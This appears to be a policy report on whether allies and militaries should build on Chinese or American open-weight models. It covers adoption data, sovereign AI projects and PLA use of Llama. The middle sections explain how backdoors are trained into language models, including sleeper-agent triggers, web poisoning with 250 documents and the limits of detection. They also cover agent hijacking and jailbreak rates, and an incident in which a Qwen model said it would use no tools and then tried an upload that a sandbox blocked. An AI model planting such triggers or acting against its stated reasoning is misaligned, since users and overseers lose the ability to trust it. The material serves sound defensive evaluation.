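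The article does not explain where the 60% comes from. If it covers all tokens, including those that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini process, it is surprisingly high. It looks more like the figures for open models alone. Lambert and Brand report that on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, the Chinese share of open-model tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. Longpre and colleagues chose not to use OpenRouter's data. The service has a limited range of models and users, and its figures favour models that customers cannot easily reach elsewhere.

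The same Chinese article cites a survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. The survey found that 89% of American businesses' spending on open models goes to Chinese ones. Kimi had 61%, and Qwen, which leads in downloads, had only 3%. Businesses may be paying providers to run very large models such as Kimi while running small Qwen models themselves, which would give Qwen many downloads but little spending.

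A large share of tokens can also bring in very little money. Anthropic charges $50 for an amount of text that DeepSeek sells for 87 cents, according to Constantin's *Thrift-maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026). If Chinese models handled 60% of all tokens at DeepSeek's price and Claude handled the rest at Anthropic's, the Chinese models would earn about 2.5% of the revenue. International Business Times' *Chinese AI Models Are Winning Users With Lower Prices* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning ten times as much revenue as their Chinese competitors.

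Michael was talking about the United States, so his figure is not evidence about allies or third countries. But American companies have the easiest access to American models, and many still pay for Kimi, so supporters of American models should be cautious about relying on loyalty to win users abroad.

### What governments build on

The best evidence about governments comes from an index by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It covers projects outside the United States and China in which a government invests in its own computing power, models or data for strategic reasons. The first edition, published in April 2026, listed 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions.

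Fifty of them were language-model projects, which Pablo Chavez, one of the index's authors, breaks down in Consensus Drift's essay *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. Of the 40 that had disclosed how they built their models, 17 trained a model from scratch, 19 started from an existing open-weight model and four did both. The 23 projects that used existing models made 36 choices in total, because some used more than one. Meta's Llama accounted for 14 of these, the French company Mistral's models for seven, Google's Gemma for six, Alibaba's Qwen for five and OpenAI's Whisper, which transcribes speech, for three. American companies had nearly two-thirds of the choices and Alibaba had 14%.

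CNAS updated the index in August. Its *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports 184 projects in 67 countries by mid-year, with American models making up three-fifths of the foreign base models. Chinese models now appeared in six countries. Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates used Qwen, while Kazakhstan built its national model with help from another Chinese company, 01.AI. According to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, Llama appeared in 14 of the 25 projects that disclosed a base model. Chavez had also counted 14 in the earlier data, so the newer projects seem to have used other base models.

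The numbers are small enough that two or three new projects could noticeably change the shares. Chavez estimates that if Qwen kept gaining one project a quarter, as it did in 2025, Chinese models could be the basis for about a quarter of new government model projects by the end of 2027. He does not regard this as a Chinese takeover, but some of these governments are close to Washington. Thailand, a US treaty ally, had two of the four Qwen projects that began in 2025. The Emirates released K2-Think, a model built on Qwen 2.5, only months after the announcement of Stargate UAE, a large data-centre project with American companies. A government can evidently buy American infrastructure and still run a Chinese model on it.

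Hardly any of these projects are military. CNAS mentions a French defence AI programme and a Ukrainian platform for defence data, but does not link either to a Chinese model, and its August account names no armed force that uses one. This is weak evidence that none does, because the index depends on public information and an army could download Qwen without announcing it.

### Singapore's national model

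AI Singapore, a government-funded research programme, released the first version of its SEA-LION model in late 2023. It wanted a model that could work in Southeast Asian languages, which most leading models handled badly. AI Singapore trained the first versions from scratch and built later ones on Llama and Gemma. In November 2025 it released a version based on Qwen3-32B, which it had trained further on text from the region.

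Qwen was attractive for this purpose because of its language coverage and its size. The Qwen family supports 119 languages and dialects, according to China Daily (2026), a state newspaper, although that figure does not measure how well it handles each of them. With its 32 billion parameters compressed to half a byte each, the model takes up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a good laptop. The smallest model in Llama 4, Meta's latest open family at the time, had 109 billion parameters, so there was no new medium-sized Llama to use instead.

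AI Singapore added the Qwen version of SEA-LION to its range without giving up American models. It had published a version based on Gemma only three months earlier. SEA-LION is also a civilian project, and Singapore has ordered F-35 fighters from the United States, so its choice of a Chinese language model for SEA-LION does not show what its armed forces would accept.

The case also suggests that Qwen's rise among governments was more sudden than Chavez's timeline implies. He lists SEA-LION as the one Qwen project that began before 2025, because the index dates projects by their announcement, but the Qwen version arrived almost two years after the announcement. Governments therefore went from hardly using Qwen to using it in five projects within about a year.

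### Why builders choose one model over another

Capability is an obvious reason to choose Chinese open models. On the two rankings that Lambert and Brand use, the best Chinese open models overtook the best American ones in late 2024 and stayed ahead. Lambert and Brand argue that a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption, because someone who can download any open model for free has little reason to choose the second best.

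But few governments can afford the chips to run a model as large as Kimi K3. The rest need the best model that will run on their own hardware, and Qwen comes in many sizes.

Price helps to explain why customers leave closed American models for Chinese ones. According to 凤凰网, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, beat Claude Fable 5 in a web-design test at a listed price of $4.40 per million output tokens, against $50 for Claude. But price doesn't explain why anyone would prefer a Chinese open model to an American open model of the same size, since both are free to download and cost about the same to run.

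Licences can make a difference even between free models. Over 80% of Chinese models with more than 20 billion parameters have fairly permissive licences, according to Hugging Face figures in 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起*. Meta's list of countries approved for military use of Llama leaves out most third countries. An American developer can avoid this disadvantage through a more permissive licence, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, without having to improve its model.

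Distrust of Washington also affects these decisions. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) argues that many countries are hedging in case the United States changes its rules, restricts access or uses their dependence as leverage. According to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, the main reaction abroad to the June 2026 cut-off of Anthropic's models was concern about an American "kill switch". The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities compel American companies to hand over data. Chatham House finds that worry about this is pushing middle powers towards open models and domestic computing.

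These fears mostly concern services that American companies run, not downloaded weights. They give governments a good reason to avoid hosted American models but only a weak reason to choose Qwen over an American open model.

Governments that use open models still depend on the developer for the next version. In 2026 Meta decided its new Muse Spark model was not suitable for open release, and Chavez warned that many national projects might have to build on a different model. Meta had published new open models by August, according to The Next Web, but governments planning several years ahead will take the interruption into account.

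The supply of Chinese models is also uncertain. Chavez notes that Alibaba has signalled a more closed approach, and The Next Web reports that Beijing has been considering limits on foreign access to China's best models. Some governments consider it dangerous to depend on either the United States or China. Possible security defects in Chinese models are a further concern for defence ministries.

### What China offers developing countries

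Chinese leaders present open models as a public good. President Xi Jinping cast China as a champion of open-source AI in his July 2026 speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, as the retired general James Marks noted in Fortune. China has also promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai, which Premier Li Qiang proposed at the 2025 conference.

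Chinese companies offer practical support along with their models. The Next Web reports that Alibaba has published more than 460 models under permissive licences and promotes them through its cloud business in Southeast Asia and Africa. It has also said it wants to charge the heaviest users. In Kazakhstan, 01.AI gave the builders of the national model direct technical support. CNAS reports that the model was apparently built on a proprietary one, which Kazakhstan could not have simply downloaded. For a country with few AI engineers, this kind of help may matter more than a slightly higher benchmark score.

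The offer has had modest results among governments so far. Ten countries entered the CNAS index in the first half of 2026, all lower- or middle-income, including Cambodia, Ghana, Pakistan and the Philippines. Of the ten, only Egypt is on CNAS's list of countries using a Chinese model. Most new projects concern computing power, where American companies are strong. NVIDIA supplies the chips for 45% of all infrastructure projects in the index.

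CNAS argues that no country, not even a close ally, will accept the dependence that comes with the full American AI stack Washington wants to export. It recommends that the United States help other countries build up their own AI with American components and make access to those components more predictable. Open models fit this approach well.

### Could a weaker American model win users back?

American models have attracted many users while performing worse than the best Chinese ones. Lambert and Brand score each new model by dividing its downloads by those of the tenth most downloaded model in its size class at the same age. A score above 1 means the new model would have made the top ten. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 19 after a week and 20 after six months, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super scored 11 after two months. Two well-known Chinese models, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7, stayed below 1.

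By May 2026 gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads, six times as many as any other model in its class. The smaller gpt-oss-20b led its class with 68.3 million. Both came out when the top Chinese open models were ahead of the top American ones. So an American developer can attract users without having the best open model, if it has a very good one in a size that people want.

It is less clear whether these successes drew users away from Chinese models. In February 2026 people downloaded Qwen models 153.6 million times, more than twice as often as the models of the next eight developers combined. Download figures cannot show whether OpenAI took users who would otherwise have chosen Qwen or attracted new ones. *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, published in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, says that overtaking Qwen in 2026 "looks impossible overall", but that there are openings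 for American models.

Developers had adopted gpt-oss by the end of 2025, when it was four months old, but governments had not, and it was not among the main base models that Chavez listed. National projects take time, and a team that changes its base model has to repeat much of its training and testing. This helps explain why Llama still leads the index long after developers turned to Qwen, and it could later slow a move away from Qwen in the same way. A skilled team can change its base model several times in two years, as Singapore's did, but that would be harder for a country that relied on a foreign company to build its model.

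American developers are particularly weak in very large open models. In five of the first seven months of 2026, the largest original American open model had fewer than 130 billion parameters, while the largest Chinese model each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion, according to 华尔街见闻. The exceptions were Nemotron 3 Ultra, from NVIDIA, and Inkling, from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. Most American open releases above 100 billion parameters were adapted or converted versions of Chinese models, so a ministry that chose one to avoid Chinese technology would still be running a Chinese model.

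A government that can run large models therefore seems unlikely to choose an American one that trails Kimi, unless it has other reasons to avoid a Chinese model. American developers have better prospects with small and medium-sized models, which most countries can afford to use and where gpt-oss has already done well.

### Mistral, Cohere and models built at home

Allies can also avoid Chinese models without choosing American ones, and Mistral is the most important alternative. Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland have built national models on its weights, and Morocco has partnered with it to develop models in Arabic, Darija and Amazigh. In December 2025 the French armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement with Mistral, making it one of the few suppliers in this field with a known allied military customer. But its models have become less popular as a base for others. After Poland's project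 in February 2025, Chavez found no new Mistral-based national model that year, despite intense European interest in technological independence.

Cohere, a Canadian company, plays a smaller part, and none of the main base models in Chavez's list is Cohere's. It published the weights of its Command A model in 2025 under a licence that allows only non-commercial use, and its main business is installing models privately for companies and governments. An ally could run a Cohere model on its own servers, but would normally need a contract.

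More governments are training their own models, partly because they fear losing access to foreign suppliers. These models now make up about 40% of the model projects in the CNAS index. In South Korea, a group led by SK Telecom trained a model with 519 billion parameters and published it under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The training took about 73 days on up to 1,536 chips from the American company NVIDIA. CNAS judges that all such models are far behind the frontier. They can still be good enough for particular tasks. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus, a model trained from scratch in Switzerland, and found that it translated confidential documents better than Llama 4 Scout.

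Domestic and European models complicate the case for American release. In France, Poland and South Korea, a new American model might replace Mistral or a national project rather than Qwen. It is more likely to displace a Chinese model in countries like Thailand, Egypt and Uganda, of which only Thailand is a US treaty ally.

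## Does it matter to a military whether its model is American or Chinese?

Replacing Qwen or Kimi with an equally good American model makes an army stronger only if the Chinese model was harming it. The harm isn't obvious, since a model on an air-gapped network cannot send secrets to Beijing and Beijing cannot switch it off. People who still think the choice matters worry that a Chinese developer may have trained hidden behaviour into the model, or that relying on Chinese models gives China influence over the countries that use them.

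### How a model can hide a behaviour

A downloaded model comes with code to run the weights. If that code is malicious, it is ordinary malware, and standard scanning tools are the first defence against it, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains. A backdoor in the weights is harder to deal with. To create one, an attacker mixes normal training data with examples that pair a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, with the behaviour the attacker wants. Training adjusts the weights to fit both the normal data and the added examples, so the model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

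In a 2024 experiment, researchers at Anthropic trained models of this kind, which they called sleeper agents. One trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and several kinds of safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. A trigger can also look innocent. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes how the current year, given in the model's instructions, could switch a sleeper agent from helpful to harmful behaviour. Such a model passes standard safety tests because the testers never give it the right year. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which the trigger was the act of fine-tuning the model. That would be a particular problem for armed forces, many of which want the weights so they can fine-tune them.

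A backdoored model on an isolated network could still write code with a security hole or leave a ship out of an intelligence summary. The attacker would have to get the trigger to the model, but that may be easy if the model reads captured documents or intercepted messages, and unnecessary if the trigger is a date.

### Why inspecting the weights does not settle the matter

The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, spent several years looking for ways to find backdoors in finished models. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call large language models a "security crisis" and describe two main approaches to detection. One looks for statistical oddities in the weights. It is fast and works best on small models when clean ones are available for comparison, but on large models the traces become too faint. The other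 works backwards to find an input that triggers the backdoor. It did better in the programme's competitions but needs far more computing power, and language models have so many possible inputs that it is infeasible for them. Even when defenders find a backdoor, they cannot be sure of removing all of it.

Microsoft has since reported some progress with a scanner that exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that created the backdoor. It prompts a model to repeat fragments of its training data, then checks whether any fragment makes the model ignore the rest of the prompt and give an unusually predictable answer. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 models with backdoors that trigger a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It was less reliable for backdoors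 that produce varied output, such as insecure code, which are closer to what a saboteur would want. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 200 times as many.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried a method that does not depend on memorisation. They took a public model that they assumed to be clean and trained it to copy the suspect model's internal calculations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Then they gave both models a wider set of prompts and looked for those on which the calculations still differed. One of their test models quoted Voldemort whenever a user wrote enthusiastically about Harry Potter. On those prompts the difference was about 200 standard deviations above normal, against fewer than four on similar prompts that did not match the trigger. The defender does not need to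 know the trigger, but the prompts have to include something related to it. A defence ministry could write prompts about its own units, weapons and code words, but it would have to guess which subjects an attacker had chosen.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved that for a large class of deep networks, whoever trains the network can plant a backdoor that nobody can detect, even with all the weights. The backdoor makes the network treat very different inputs as nearly the same. The proof does not show that anyone can do this to a model like Kimi. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that an earlier construction does extend to language models, but that construction relies on a form of cryptography that is still impractical.

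So a clean scan is weak evidence that a large model is safe, whether the model is American or Chinese. But an ally has much less reason to suspect an American developer of wanting the ally's army to fail.

### Outsiders can plant a trigger too

Outsiders could also attack a model, because language models learn from huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested how much of that text an attacker would need to control. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained some normal text, then a trigger, then gibberish.

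One hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size. The models wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but needed no more poisoned documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

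The study weakens the idea that an American model is safe because Americans trained it. Chinese or Russian agents can put documents on the web, and American developers may collect them. A Chinese developer that wanted a backdoor would have a much easier job, since it controls all of the training. But the study's backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is easy to plant and easy to notice. The study does not show that 250 web pages could teach a model to overlook a particular missile launcher, or that the result holds for models hundreds of times larger. The effect also slowly weakened when the researchers continued training a poisoned model on clean data.

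### Security tests of DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi

The most detailed government tests of Chinese models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights itself instead of using the company's servers, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The results are therefore relevant to a military that would do the same.

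One test measured agent hijacking, which CAISI defines as an attack that hides malicious instructions in the data an AI agent reads. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. In another test, which used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

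Hijacking is a more serious weakness for an army than jailbreaking, because an enemy could plant instructions in a document that it expects a headquarters to process. Jailbreaking mostly gets around a model's refusals, which armed forces want to remove anyway.

Later tests suggest that the weak security of Chinese models isn't permanent. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) reported that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against the model, which was made by the Beijing company also known as Zhipu. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models in the test, but not as long as the closed American ones. An ally choosing between an American and a Chinese open model therefore has to compare those two models directly, because it can't assume that the American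 one will be as secure as GPT-5 or Claude.

The British institute and CAISI also tested Kimi K3 together that month, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) assessed its skill at cyberattack. Kimi K3 helped with offensive work without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. That is a public safety concern, but a military cyber unit might well prefer such a model.

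### Political slant

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so some slant is to be expected.

The size of a Chinese model's political slant depends on the language of the question. In late 2025, CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, politically sensitive questions in four languages and measured the share of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points that its answers agreed with. The average was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and lower still in Spanish and Arabic. This slant would hardly affect a model that drafts repair schedules, but it would affect one that helps analyse Chinese politics or intentions, especially in Taiwan, where officers would ask in Chinese.

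In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike tested whether political words in a prompt change the quality of the code a model writes. Researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as a financial institution based in Tibet. They sent every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. Another language model judged whether the code was secure. It identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on a sample of 85 answers that a person had also scored.

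In CrowdStrike's tests, 19% of the full DeepSeek-R1 model's answers contained vulnerable code when the prompt didn't describe the customer. Lawfare noted that the figure for one Western open model was 16%. DeepSeek's figure rose to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The model also wrote significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. It refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, often after planning a full answer in its reasoning. CrowdStrike ran the weights with no outside filter, so the refusals came from the model itself and would persist offline.

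CrowdStrike considered it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code, although the effect closely resembles a backdoor because a few words unrelated to the task make the code worse. It suggested instead that political training had taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things, and that the association spread to its work for them. CrowdStrike also tested descriptions involving the South China Sea disputes and companies in Taiwan, but it did not name either among the clearest effects. Nobody seems to have published a similar test with allied armies as the customers, although it would be cheap to run.

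A model's country of origin is also a poor guide to whether it has this problem. In CrowdStrike's tests, a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers often showed even stronger biases than R1. An ally that wants to avoid these biases has to know what a model was trained on as well as which company published it.

### Has anyone found deliberate sabotage?

None of these tests found a backdoor planted by a Chinese developer, and no such case is publicly known. Researchers built all the sleeper agents and poisoned models described above.

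The case that came closest occurred in October 2026, when Cohere asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting an attack. The model wrote in its visible reasoning that it would not use any tools, then tried to upload a test string to an address on Alibaba's cloud. Cohere's sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, blocked the connection. Check Point, a security company, replayed the moment 64 times (*Backdoor or Confused Agent?*, 2026), and the destination varied between replays (Wes, *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, 2026). That variation fits a confused model better than a spying one, because a spy would presumably send the data to an address it controlled. Either way, the upload would have failed on an air-gapped network.

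Brookings complains that American calls to restrict Chinese open models cite alleged threats to national security "with little to no supporting evidence". That fairly describes the public record on sabotage, but it is less fair on security and political slant, where CAISI and CrowdStrike have published measurements, though some are of models that are now old. Open models are easier to evaluate than closed ones, as Brookings also argues, because anyone can examine them. This access allowed CrowdStrike to show that the refusals were in DeepSeek's weights, but examining a large model does not rule out a well-hidden trigger.

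The lack of known cases is also less reassuring for armies than for businesses. A government that had planted a hidden trigger in a model for use in a war over Taiwan would have no reason to use it before the war. Planting one would still be risky for China, because the weights stay public permanently, detection methods are improving, and a single confirmed discovery could ruin the foreign business of every Chinese AI company.

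Ordinary precautions reduce the risk, whatever its size. Reese and colleagues recommend checking where a model came from, attacking it in tests before use, filtering its inputs and monitoring its behaviour in use. They would recommend the same for an American model, partly because models can develop exploitable flaws by accident. A military planning to fight China would still be sensible to keep Chinese models out of targeting and weapons code, as long as it had a good alternative. A Mistral model or one trained domestically would remove this worry just as well as an American one. For translation or office work, or for a military with no dispute with China, the evidence so far does not justify giving up much performance to avoid a Chinese model.

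A US law passed in December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. An ally whose software has to work closely with American systems may find it easier to avoid Chinese models too, whether or not it shares the American concern about them.

### Technology that carries rules

Chinese models could give China influence over the countries that use them even without sabotage. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's open models with the telephone and internet equipment that Huawei and ZTE sold around the world. Chinese state banks financed these sales on terms that no private competitor could match. In 2006 ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion to build a national network, without asking it to open up its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but the government lost so much bargaining power that it split the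 next contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some.

American officials feared that Huawei's equipment contained backdoors. Sharma points out that no case of China using one for espionage has been publicly confirmed, and argues that its power came from being the supplier customers had to return to. Replacing the equipment was also expensive. The United States set aside $1.9 billion to do so in rural networks, but the approved costs rose to $4.98 billion, and the work was still unfinished after six years.

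She sees the same pattern in AI. The weights are free, but running them takes chips, cloud services and trained engineers, which Chinese companies are also keen to supply. DeepSeek released one model in a number format it said was designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. Eight Chinese chipmakers had a later DeepSeek model running on the day it came out.

Some Chinese scholars describe influence as a benefit of open models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes Zhang Huibin, a professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, who argues in an article with Xu Lei that countries that receive Chinese models as a public good will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it". Zhang calls this "using technology to carry rules" and considers it more persuasive than exporting rules alone.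 This is a legal scholar's prediction, not a government plan, but it resembles the White House's hope that American open models will become global standards.

Using a Chinese model seems more likely to influence civilian regulators than armies. A country that builds its public services on Qwen might adopt Chinese tests and technical formats because its engineers already know them. An army that runs Qwen on its own network, with its own doctrine and data, has much less reason to adopt Chinese rules.

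### What power remains after a download

Huawei's customers relied on the company for spare parts, repairs and upgrades, but users can run a downloaded copy of Qwen without Alibaba's help. Sharma accepts that the comparison with Huawei fails for the weights themselves. Zhang and Xu make a similar point from China's side, arguing that users of even a Chinese closed model could be cut off. By the same logic, an Egyptian ministry that holds Qwen's weights need not fear that Beijing will cut off its access.

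China's remaining power lies mostly in the next release, which Beijing may withhold. This matters less if a military can easily switch models. Sharma considers the dependence shallow for now, because a ministry that can retrain on an American model within a few months can still switch. Moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days, so using a Chinese model does not yet tie a military to particular hardware. She expects switching to become harder if adapted models, software and experienced engineers build up around the Chinese model families.

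Security approvals and field tests make changing models more expensive for an army than for a civilian ministry. How often an army needs to change depends on what it uses the model for. An army that uses one to search maintenance manuals may not need a new model for years, but one that uses it to find flaws in enemy software will soon need a better one.

The same reasoning applies to American models. If allies and third countries all ran American weights, Washington would have none of the control it used over hosted models in June 2026. That is largely why they find American open models attractive. The United States would gain goodwill as a useful supplier, engineers abroad who know its models, and customers who hope for the next release. It would also keep China from gaining these advantages.

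Washington seems to gain more influence from controlling chips than from which model a country chooses. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign AI" system that would run DeepSeek on Huawei chips. It withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure, although neither the model nor the chips were American.

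## What have rival armed forces done with American models?

In the best-documented case of a rival force building on an American open-weight model, Chinese army researchers used Meta's Llama to make a military assistant called ChatBIT. Analysts have since found more cases in Chinese papers, patents and purchasing records. Most are experiments, and several rely on closed American models, whose weights the Chinese teams never had.

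### ChatBIT

In June 2024, six Chinese researchers published a paper on a 13-billion-parameter Llama model they had fine-tuned to answer questions on military subjects and help process intelligence. Some of them worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body, and others at civilian universities. Reuters reported on the paper that November in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024).

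Reuters identifies the model as Llama 2 but gives its release date as February 2023, when Meta released the first Llama. Either version was about a year old when the paper came out. The model was also small. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released a month after the paper, had 31 times as many parameters.

The researchers trained ChatBIT on only 100,000 records of military dialogue. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called that "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models, and doubted that the project had achieved much. Meta had an interest in playing ChatBIT down, and fine-tuning always takes far less data than the original training. But ChatBIT's dataset was also small compared with that of EdgeRunner AI, which used 16 times as many records for its American military model.

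ChatBIT's reported test results don't show that it came close to GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023. Reuters reported that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, explains that the comparison was with Vicuna-13B, a general-purpose chatbot made from the same small Llama model, and that the 90% figure was a claim about Vicuna. ChatBIT scored higher on BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how closely the wording of an answer matches a reference text. It also correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory, which Vicuna got wrong. A model fine-tuned on military dialogue ought to beat a general chatbot on military questions.

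The researchers did not say whether the PLA had put ChatBIT into service. They wrote that, after further work, they would explore using it for strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions.

Meta's licence prohibited military use, but in practice it restrained only American forces, which obeyed it. Meta told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorised, though it could do little to enforce the ban. American forces had to wait for Meta's permission, which came days after the Reuters report, and Fortune (2024) called the timing slightly awkward. In *China's Military Is Using Meta's AI. So What?* (2024), the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, pointed out that the PLA had been at least five months ahead of American forces.

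The think tank also argued that such an old, weak model was little cause for concern, since even Meta's newest models were not far ahead of what Chinese companies could build. DeepSeek-V2.5 already matched Llama 3 70B on most benchmarks. The think tank worried more about later releases, because it expected chip controls to widen the American lead, and a future open model might then let China catch up overnight. ChatBIT is therefore good evidence that the PLA will use American weights when they are useful, but it is not much of a guide to how much the PLA would gain from a better model.

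Two Chinese arms companies also experimented with Llama 2. Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China used it to develop ways for aircraft to jam enemy radar. Llama 2 chose the general settings, and a second program, which learned by trial and error, adjusted them from moment to moment. According to Cheung, this raised the reward score in a simulation by 25–31%. The researchers defined the score themselves, so it does not show how well the method would work against a real radar. A science institute at NORINCO, which makes weapons for the Chinese army, studied Llama 2 as a way to control simulated troops in training exercises.

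### Patents, tenders and a commercial product

In *Artificial Eyes*, a June 2025 report from the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) examined a wider range of evidence for signs that the PLA was using generative AI in intelligence work: military newspapers, academic papers, patents, purchasing records and contractors' websites. Haver concluded that the PLA and its suppliers had very likely built intelligence tools with models from Meta and OpenAI, among others, as well as Chinese ones.

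Four of the patent applications that PLA bodies filed in 2024 name American models. The National University of Defense Technology proposed an assistant for processing satellite images and repeatedly cited two small Meta models, Llama 2 7B and Code Llama 7B. The Academy of Military Science's war research institute wanted to turn political and economic news into structured data, and discussed fine-tuning a model through OpenAI's interface for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Another of the academy's institutes planned to write Chinese news briefs from English websites, and mentioned Llama alongside several Chinese models.

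The fourth application, for a system that summarises intelligence, shows that naming a model in a patent is weak evidence of having used it. The application lists GPT-4, Claude and Llama, but also Gopher, Chinchilla and Sparrow, which Google DeepMind never released to the public. The inventors were evidently listing models that might suit their method rather than ones they had used.

The most ambitious patent in the study, from NORINCO's ordnance research academy, proposes training a military language model on material from spies, intercepted signals, satellite imagery, captured or foreign equipment and public sources. It starts from ChatGLM, an open model from Tsinghua University and Zhipu, and involves no American model.

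Tianji, a military model from the Chinese contractor DataExa, comes closer to actual use. DataExa says that Tianji serves more than 70 military purposes, from command to coordinating drones, and names the PLA's army, navy and regional commands among its clients. In October 2023 it said it had developed Tianji on a platform that included Llama, ChatGLM and BLOOM, an open model from the international BigScience project. But DataExa's video shows its intelligence chatbot running on ChatGLM, and a patent application it filed in 2024 uses Qwen. Llama may have contributed to Tianji, but DataExa's material does not show what it contributed. Haver thinks that the company probably supplies generative AI to the PLA, but does not report that the PLA bought Tianji.

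Purchasing records are just as hard to interpret. In August 2024 a research institute of the state shipbuilding company asked for software that would work with an "OpenAI interface". Haver inferred that the institute was probably seeking OpenAI's technology. That is possible, but many other developers also accept requests in OpenAI's format, so the institute may only have wanted compatibility with a common technical standard.

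Haver also reports that the ChatBIT paper described current language models as too prone to inventing facts for direct use in open-source intelligence, a point the news coverage mostly missed. Haver does not judge whether the technical claims in any of these documents are true, and warns that people who develop or sell such tools have a reason to exaggerate.

### The July 2026 review

In July 2026 Reuters reported on a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents (Baptista 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*). Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, analysed over 60 of the papers, and Reuters found about two dozen more military-linked cases. The review concerned distillation, which requires a model's answers but not its weights.

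In the clearest case, researchers at PLA Unit 96941 in Beijing wanted software that could explain military computer code, but considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of code, then trained a Chinese model on those summaries so that it could run entirely inside military networks, according to the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline's version of the Reuters report. Reuters calls the code sensitive, but the team may have used harmless code for training and kept the secret code for the finished model, because sending classified code to OpenAI would have defeated the purpose.

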